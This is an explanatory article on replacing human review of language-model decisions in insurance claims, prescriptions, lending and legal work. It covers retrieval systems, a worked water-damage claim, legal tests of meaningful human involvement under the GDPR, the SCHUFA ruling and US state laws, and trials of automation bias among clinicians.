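# Ending human review of AI decisions in insurance, medicine, law and finance

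## How a language model comes to decide a claim, a refill or a loan

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks an individual decision made by an AI system, before or after it takes effect. Insurers, clinics, law firms and lenders can now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read documents and apply them to one person's case. The model may work out whether a policy covers a loss, whether a patient can renew a prescription, or whether an application meets a lender's rules. Some of this is already routine. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 84% used AI for some operational purpose and 44% used it in adjudicating claims. Neither figure measures how many decisions took effect without a person checking them.

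### From a question to a written answer

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. It writes whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction many times. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. False or misleading output of this kind is called hallucination.

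A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, and the training text never included the client's file. A model answering from memory also can't point to the passage that supports its answer. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and a language model writes its answer from them. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that 60% of the systems businesses build around language models use some form of RAG.

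Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and builds an index of them (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*). The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, with some overlap between passages. This is fast but can separate text that belongs together. In an insurance contract, that could leave an exclusion in one passage and its exception in the next.

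Many systems rewrite a customer's question before searching, because customers and contracts often use different words. A homeowner may write that there is "water all over the kitchen", while the term in the contract is accidental discharge from a plumbing system. The search usually combines two techniques. One matches exact words, which works well for names and form numbers but badly for paraphrase. The other converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The system may then reorder the results and discard the weak ones, because models use long, cluttered text less well than short text.

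The software pastes the surviving passages and the question into the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer. The answer is grounded if the passages support every statement in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for instance when the search missed a document that changes the result.

Systems differ in whether the designer or the model controls these steps. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order in advance. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An agentic system can recover from a poor first search because the model can read the results and try again. A fixed pipeline may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions. In regulated work, it also lets the designer make sure that every claim triggers a search for amendments to the policy. In an agentic system, that search may depend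 on the model's choice in each case.

### From an answer to an action

Some systems only answer questions. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026), 154 students and employees of Laval University each spent half an hour questioning a RAG system about Quebec car insurance. They rated almost 82% of its 3,759 answers positively and fewer than 3% negatively. But one of the more knowledgeable participants noticed that it had invented an exclusion in the province's standard form, and another received two contradictory answers to the same question. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since a reader who doesn't know the contract cannot spot a false clause. None of the answers affected anyone's claim, and the person reading each one could ignore it.

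Some systems go a step closer to action by recommending what to do. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained models on millions of past warranty claims to propose a corrective action from the written description of the fault. The proposal is meant to speed up the work of the claim adjuster, who still makes the decision.

Very little has to change for such a system to act. The model writes its conclusion in a fixed format, with fields for "pay" or "refuse", the amount and the payee, and ordinary software reads the fields and carries out the decision. Text that would be advice on an adjuster's screen becomes a payment order if the software sends it to the bank. A model connected to a pharmacy's system can compare a patient's record with the renewal rules and send the prescription. A lender's system can compare an application and a credit file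 with the lending policy and send the refusal, and a law firm's can file a document with a court.

A *retrieval decision* here means a decision that a language model makes by looking up documents or records and applying them to a case. Straight-through processing is the industry term for a system handling a case from start to finish with no person involved.

### A water-damage claim

Water damage is one of the most common reasons for a home insurance claim, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Leaks, water damage and mold*. The following case is invented, but its terms come from real contracts.

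A homeowner reports that a pipe under the kitchen sink burst while the family was at work. The insurer's system holds three documents that matter:

- **The base policy.** It follows a homeowners form published by the Oklahoma Insurance Department (2022). The insurer pays for damage from an accidental discharge of water from plumbing, and for opening up the building to reach the broken part. It does not pay for the pipe itself. Seepage over weeks, months or years falls outside the policy, unless the leak was hidden and nobody in the household knew of it.
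- **An endorsement**, meaning a later document that changes the policy. The homeowner's endorsement dates from the last renewal and removes insurance cover for any leak that goes on for 14 days or more, "whether hidden or not". That wording is from a real endorsement quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Winterizing Gone Awry* (2015).
- **The plumber's report.** The plumber found a fresh split in the supply pipe, with no old staining or rot around it, and estimated that the water had run for about four hours.

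Endorsements are hard for a search system to handle because they rarely make sense alone. *Special Provisions*, an endorsement for homeowners in Maine, consists largely of instructions to replace numbered paragraphs of the base policy, leaving the rest in force. Someone reading only the base policy could not tell that a paragraph had been replaced.

The system works through the claim in the same order as a human adjuster. It confirms that the policy was in force on the day and that the claimant is the policyholder. It learns from the plumber's report that the pipe split suddenly a few hours before the leak was discovered. Its search returns the clause on accidental discharge and the endorsement. Four hours is less than 14 days, so the exclusion does not apply and the insurer owes payment. The repair estimate lists $9,000 for the floor and cabinets, $400 for opening and closing the wall, and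 $250 for the pipe. The system leaves out the pipe, subtracts the homeowner's $1,000 deductible, and arrives at $8,400, which is the correct result. It sends the payment and a letter that cites both clauses.

Suppose the plumber had found rot inside the wall and evidence of two months of dripping that nobody could have seen. The insurer would pay under the base policy alone but refuse under the endorsement. A refusal is an *adverse decision*, one that goes against the person concerned. The outcome therefore depends on whether the search retrieves the endorsement.

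Some claims fall between the two versions. In the dispute PropertyCasualty360 describes, pipes froze and broke, and water then ran for more than 14 days. The insurer refused to pay for the cabinets and panelling, treating the damage to them as seepage. The objection was that all the damage came from a single sudden break. A system could retrieve every relevant passage in that file and still have to decide a question on which people who know the contract disagree.

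In *InsClaimBench* (2026), researchers from Fudan and Nanjing universities gave six models 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, working on a sample, made the right payment decision about 97% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they had the itemised rules in front of them and the models did not when deciding whether to pay. The researchers also altered single facts, much as the plumber's report changes above. Where the new fact should have reversed an intermediate finding, such as the cause of the loss, models that had judged the original correctly got the altered version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. On these results, an insurer that connected one of the six models directly to its payment system would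 make many mistakes, though the results don't show how a system built around one insurer's own contracts would perform.

### Where a person can stand

A firm that uses such a system can place people at five points.

| Position | Cases a person sees | What the person can do about a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case before release | All | Stop it |
| Check every case afterwards | All | Reverse it once it has taken effect |
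| Check a sample | A chosen fraction | Reverse those in the sample and look for a pattern |
| Take escalated cases only | Those the system passes on | Stop it, if the system passed it on |
| Hear appeals | Those the affected people contest | Reverse it after a complaint |

"Removing human review" means moving down this list. Firms often combine positions. For example, an insurer might let the system pay small claims alone, send large ones to an adjuster, and audit a few of the rest each month. The system's coverage is the share of cases it settles alone.

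The first position is the only one in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this the moment when oversight can matter most, because the operator can still prevent the harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). An adjuster who reads the water-damage file a week after the $8,400 has gone out can only ask for the money back. If the claim was wrongly refused, the adjuster can still pay it, but the family has already spent a week with a ruined kitchen. The next section discusses whether a quick glance before the output takes effect counts as review in law.

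Reviewing only a sample of decisions saves most of the labour but leaves most individual errors uncorrected. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), and asks that samples include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Suppose an insurer settles 1,000 claims a month and gets 20 wrong. A random 10% sample will contain two of those errors on average, and the other 18 will stand unless someone complains. The sample is useful mainly for what those two errors reveal about the system.

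Escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person, seems the most efficient form of human review because people see only the hard cases, but it works only if the system can identify them. The EDPS lists this among the flawed assumptions about oversight, since a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a way to hand the case over. Designers can write rules for some cases, such as sending a file to an adjuster when the homeowner says the leak began on Tuesday and the plumber says January. Such a rule won't catch a missing endorsement, because nothing in the retrieved passages conflicts.

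Appeals put the burden of challenging a mistake on the person affected, so they don't catch overpayments, which a homeowner has no reason to contest. Even people who have good reason to appeal often don't. Mello and colleagues note that patients appeal only a small fraction of health insurers' denials, partly because they have trouble understanding the denial letters.

### Why firms want to end review, and why the law takes an interest

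The first reasons to automate are cost and volume. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) says that the number and cost of an insurer's staff limit how many claim documents they can read. Delay matters to customers as much as to firms. In prior authorisation, where an American health insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it, waiting for a reviewer postpones care. Because most of these requests are approved, Mello and colleagues think the clearly allowable ones are suited to automation, which would free reviewers for complicated cases.

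Firms also hope that models will be more consistent than people. In *InsClaimBench*, two experts reading the same files agreed on about 91% of individual judgements. Using a single model for every claim might reduce such disagreement, but the contradictory answers in the Quebec study suggest that it won't do so automatically. A model that is consistently wrong about a clause will also repeat the mistake in every claim that clause affects.

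Insurance, medicine, law and finance are regulated for reasons that predate AI. Their customers usually can't judge the work, such as whether an exclusion applies or a dose is safe. Governments and professional bodies therefore decide who may practise, and they can withdraw a licence. They also impose duties towards clients, patients and courts. Under the English judicial guidance, for example, lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they put before a court, whatever tool produced it. Some of the harm from mistakes is also hard to undo. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim late, with interest, but a missed filing deadline may end a lawsuit, a family refused a mortgage may lose the house it had found, and a patient can't undo taking the wrong drug.

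## What the law counts as human review

Several laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took part in it. Under European data protection law, for example, a bank needs special grounds to let software refuse a loan by itself. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person plays a real part before it takes effect, but it can be difficult to decide what counts as a real part. An adjuster who opens a water-damage file, reads the endorsement and checks the plumber's dates has clearly taken part, while one who ticks a list of 50 claims and presses "approve" has acted, but not in a way that could have changed the result.

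*Meaningful review* is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the decision. For example, an insurance adjuster who isn't given an endorsement can't see that it changed the policy, and one without enough time won't read it. An adjuster who doesn't understand how endorsements work may read it and miss its effect. One who spots the system's mistake but needs a manager's permission to override it can only report it. Few laws mention all four conditions, and many require much less.

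### How the wording differs

In a survey for the Social Science Research Council, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) found that American bills use a confusing range of terms. Some forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI. Others require a "final" human decision-maker, or human "oversight", "review" or "meaningful review". These phrases can lead to different results in the same case.

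A ban on relying solely on AI may require very little, because any human contribution satisfies its literal wording. A rule that a person must make the final decision doesn't specify what that person has to read before deciding. A requirement that review be "meaningful" sets a standard of quality, but firms can only guess what that standard is unless the law defines it.

"Oversight" may not involve reviewing individual cases. *AI and Human Oversight*, by Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in decisions as they happen, from a human "on the loop", who monitors a system and steps in when something looks wrong. A claims manager who studies error rates every Monday is on the loop, even if nobody at the insurer has opened the homeowner's file.

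Khan sorts the bills into four classes:

| Class | What the person must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Take some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Worker in command | Reject, change or override the output | The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let health workers override clinical software |
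| Greater weight for human evaluation | Gather evidence independently | A 2026 California bill would make employers corroborate an algorithm's recommendation before firing someone |
| Protected tasks | Do the task personally | A 2026 Illinois bill would bar AI from making nursing assessments and discharge decisions |

The first class is the easiest to satisfy with a token reviewer. Some bills excuse a business from disclosing that it used AI once a person has reviewed the document, and Khan warns that this lets businesses avoid disclosure with a cursory look. Worker-in-command bills give reviewers the right to override the AI, but that right is of little use to someone with 20 seconds per file. An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, addressed that problem by barring performance targets that might push workers to accept a model's recommendation. The later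 version Khan describes drops that ban.

The third class comes closest to meaningful review because it specifies what the reviewer must do, though it would also remove much of the saving from automation. For the water-damage claim, the adjuster would have to read the policy and the plumber's report and reach a view on them, instead of judging whether the system's letter sounded reasonable.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

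The most influential test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) split this into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have one of those effects.

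Although the article is worded as a right, the Court reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

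An insurer in the EU that let a model settle the water-damage claim alone would probably rely on the contract exception. A clinic that let a model renew prescriptions alone would face a further obstacle, because those decisions use health data. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

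The SCHUFA case concerned a loan decision made partly by a machine and partly by a bank. The bank had refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and a general account of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

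The Court rejected this argument. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The Court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection, because the agency would not have had to explain the score to her, and the lender would have had to give her an explanation without knowing how the score worked.

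Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets it as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but almost always follow the score. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, asks what "draws strongly" means in practice. The Court gave no percentage. It classified the agency's score as a decision, but didn't rule on how closely a bank employee must examine an application for the bank's own decision to count as human.

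The reasoning in SCHUFA is still a problem for companies that sell AI decisions as "recommendations". Suppose a software company reads claim files for an insurer and marks each one "pay" or "refuse", and the insurer's adjusters refuse nearly every claim marked "refuse". By analogy with SCHUFA, the mark may already be the decision. The analogy is weaker when the insurer runs the model itself, because the firm that has to explain the decision then also has the information to do so. But the insurer would still have to show that its adjusters contributed something.

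The EU is now revising Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique by the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from Article 22's general ban. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep the ban in principle.

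Member states have leaned towards the authorities' position. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but would make the contract exception easier to use. A firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. Employing adjusters would therefore no longer count against the insurer if it automated the claim.

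The member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. On 25 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not done so. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that settle home insurance claims. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the article's stated aim, which is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

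Article 14 mainly regulates design. The maker must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The design must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a lender to have a person check each loan. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that the GDPR counts as solely automated.

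These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, which the law firm Steptoe called the most significant of its proposed changes to the AI Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so Article 14 would not bind lenders' credit-scoring systems until then.

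### Britain and three American states

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 but tightened the definition of a solely automated decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it.

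Britain's general ban on automating significant decisions now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health records. A firm can automate other significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Whether an adjuster was meaningfully involved therefore affects which safeguards the customer receives more than whether the firm may automate.

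California has written the most detailed definition. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who does three things:

- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- analyses that output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

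This definition covers information, competence and authority, but not the time a reviewer needs to analyse a file. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 the main duties, which include giving notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out, do not yet apply to them. The rules also cover less of the work in regulated fields than they first appear to. Lending and health care are on the list of significant decisions, but insurance is not, and California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already protect.

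Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed its main duties from February to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026 before they took effect. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Like the original, it gives people a way to get human review after an adverse decision but does not require a person to check every decision beforehand.

Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act began to apply on 1 October 2026, according to the date implied by *AI law is live in nine days* (Cueto, 2026). Its provisions on automated decisions concern employment, so they don't govern claims, prescriptions or loans. A change to the state's privacy law is more relevant to what counts as review. Residents' right to opt out of profiling used to cover only "solely" automated decisions, but since July 2026 it has applied to automated decisions generally.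 Companies therefore have one less reason to add a token reviewer, although the law exempts many banks and insurers.

### Four hard cases

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and flagged mismatches for a company doctor to deny. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI and that nobody lost care because the reviews came after treatment.

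A doctor signed each denial, so the process could pass a test of "human involvement", and perhaps one that required a physician's final decision. It would fail California's definition if that applied, because no one can analyse a patient's other relevant information in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's best defence is that a mismatch between two codes may leave nothing to analyse, since a longer look at the codes wouldn't change the answer if the plan doesn't pay for a test with that diagnosis. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the software has made the decision. Reading the medical record might also have shown that the clinic had entered the wrong diagnosis, which comparing codes can't reveal.

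In the version of the water-damage claim where the leak had dripped unseen for two months, suppose the system misses the endorsement and the adjuster sees only its summary, which reads, "Hidden leak, unknown to household, covered under base policy." Even an experienced adjuster with an hour to spare and full authority would approve the payment, because the summary is consistent. Under California's wording, this is probably not human involvement, since the adjuster hasn't examined the other relevant information. The outcome under the British test is less certain, because the adjuster has thought about the case, but only about the part that the system found.

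Giving the adjuster access to the whole file would help, if they have time to read it. Links to the passages the system retrieved would help less, because the missing endorsement wouldn't be among them. A better design would show the adjuster a list of every document attached to the policy, including any the search missed.

Auditing a sample of automated decisions afterwards doesn't make them human decisions. The British test concerns involvement "in the taking of the decision", and an audit happens after the decision is taken. If an insurer audits 10% of its settled claims each month, the other 90% have no human involvement at any stage. The audit may still give the insurer good control over its system, and it can support the case for automating. It is one way to meet the expectation in the GDPR's preamble, which the CJEU cites, that firms correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error.

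**Review only on appeal.** Khan asks whether a human is there by default or only on request, and the laws described above differ on this. Under the GDPR, human intervention on request is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits, so a promise to hear appeals can't take a decision outside the prohibition. In California, a business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. An opt-out can bring in a person before a borrower is refused, while an appeal leaves the refusal standing until the borrower objects and wins. Few patients appeal health insurers' denials, as the previous section noted, so many mistakes would never reach the reviewer.

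### Is a demanding test worth its cost?

The argument for requiring all four conditions is that a reviewer is there to change wrong decisions, and if any condition is missing, some will go through however conscientious the reviewer is. A token reviewer can even leave the customer worse off than no reviewer, because under a "not solely" rule the firm may escape the duties that come with automation. The homeowner, for example, could lose the right to contest the refusal because an adjuster spent a second on it.

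The reviewer's expertise must also fit the task. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, point out that organisations often call for a human in the loop without saying which human. A reviewer checking accuracy needs to know the subject, and one checking legal compliance needs to know the rules. They argue that the wrong choice can create a false sense of security or add new errors.

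One objection to longer reviews is their cost. An insurer with 1,000 claims a month would need 20 minutes of staff time to check each claim for 1.2 seconds, but 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time adjusters, to spend 15 minutes on each. Customers would pay for the extra staff time and wait longer, though most reviews would only confirm decisions that were already right. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that review can cause harmful delay in emergencies, and they would match the amount of oversight to the risk. Dinstein and Kim see no need for human involvement when a chatbot helps someone find a form, but think approving a reimbursement may justify it.

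The expense of meaningful review is a good reason not to require it for every decision, but it does not justify a weak definition. A firm that finds proper review too expensive can say that its decisions are automated and meet the legal conditions for automation, which in Britain now means giving people notice and a real chance to contest the decision. If the law defines human review too loosely, the firm can avoid both the cost of review and the duties that apply to automated decisions.

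Regulators can't easily tell whether a human review was meaningful. Time records can expose the worst cases, since nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer can also leave a file open for ten minutes without looking at it. The agreement rate, or how often the reviewer reaches the same decision as the machine, is not much better evidence. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time. A perfect reviewer would agree with it on 99% of files, and someone who approved every decision without reading would agree on 100%. If an inspector pulled 100 files at random, there would be a 37% chance that the perfect reviewer had overturned none of them. A test based on how strongly a firm "draws" on the machine's output has the same weakness, because people should follow an accurate system nearly all the time.

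An inspector could learn more by slipping files with known mistakes into the reviewer's queue and counting how many come back corrected, but none of the laws above requires this. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argued in 2022 that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that requiring them to try gives flawed algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Green would shift the main burden to institutions, which would have to justify using a system at all. If Green is right about people's abilities, a reviewer could still miss most of the machine's errors even when all four conditions are met.

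## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The case for having a person check a machine's decisions depends on four premises:

1. The machine makes mistakes.
2. Reviewers notice them.
3. Reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil.
4. The improvement is worth the cost and the delay.

If any of these premises is false, the case fails. Adjusters who spotted most of a system's mistakes could still leave customers worse off if they also overturned many correct decisions. The trials described below mostly studied doctors. Adjusters, lawyers and loan officers do similar work when they compare a draft with a file, but their training differs and they may never learn that they were wrong, so the trials' percentages may not apply to them.

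### How often the machine is wrong

Few people dispute the first premise, that the models make errors. In the insurance benchmark described earlier, every model got at least a fifth of its payment decisions wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases in which general doctors had asked specialists for advice. A panel of doctors, most of them specialists, rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Following a model's advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Four medical tools that use retrieval had the lowest rates. Even the worst model was safer than doing nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

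More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch, as the case of the missing endorsement showed.

### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt the second premise is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. These results show that experience reduces the bias without removing it, but they don't predict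 how many errors radiologists miss in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound advice. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 12-point average. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice,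 according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers might catch more errors if they can compare the machine's answer with a cited source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a retrieval system for questions about skin disease. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers with their sources, judged whether the sources supported them, and could change their own answers.

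The citations helped doctors when CORA was right but did harm when it was wrong. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so misleading citations may have been more common on difficult questions. Still, an insurance system that cites a real policy clause but overlooks the endorsement that replaced it would also produce a wrong answer that a source seems to support.

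Longer explanations may not help reviewers catch an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Other studies found much less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. Pathologists look at the tissue themselves, which may explain why they deferred less than doctors judging a written answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had interviewed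 the patient beforehand. That is evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they caught.

Lawyers and judges miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which a lawyer submitted a filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the decisions in an order that an appeal court later set aside. One case can't show how often this happens, but anyone could have found these errors by looking up the citations.

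Human reviewers may stop checking for errors because errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this idea on an AI reviewer that received short financial briefs and could look up any line of the companies' accounts. When 2% of the briefs contained a wrong figure, the reviewer looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The experiment did not test people, but an adjuster who has opened 49 correct files in a row has an obvious reason to skim the fiftieth.

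### Correcting decisions and spoiling them

Two publications from 2024 cast doubt on the third premise. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

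The other, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), was a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better where people alone had outperformed the AI.

Later trials have found more benefit from combining doctors with AI, but mostly in comparison with doctors working alone. A second trial led by Goh, with 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients, found that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (cited in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*). *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion. *AI Consilium* points out that doctors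 with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. In a randomised study of 101 American doctors, Wu and colleagues found that a much newer model, GPT-5.4, improved the doctors' scores. The doctors still scored below several leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them.

Whether a firm can end review depends on the comparison with the machine alone. The CORA study allows a rough version of it. Its published counts imply the following totals for 736 answers:

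| CORA's answer | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Judged as reviewers of CORA's answers, the doctors caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of those cases, they had kept their own first answer.

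This is not a fair test of clinical review. The questions came from public exam collections, which the model may have seen in training, and a doctor with a patient in the room knows things that no exam question contains. But the calculation applies to any reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *s* the share of right decisions that reviewers spoil. If reviewers put right every error they catch, review reduces the number of errors only if

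*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2% are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 200 errors correct 120 decisions. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors, so review removes only 22 errors overall. If a better model halves the error rate to 1%, the same reviewers correct 60 decisions and wrongly change 99, and the insurer would make 39 fewer mistakes without them. At the rates in the CORA study, review would have helped only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

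The formula counts all errors equally, but a firm does not have to. If wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one, the insurer could let reviewers overturn refusals but require a second opinion before they overturn a payment, so that no single reviewer could turn a correct payment into a wrongful refusal.

People can also trust a machine too little. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose talk appears in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help didn't improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. The trials suggest that even experts are poor at judging when to defer to the AI and when to resist it.

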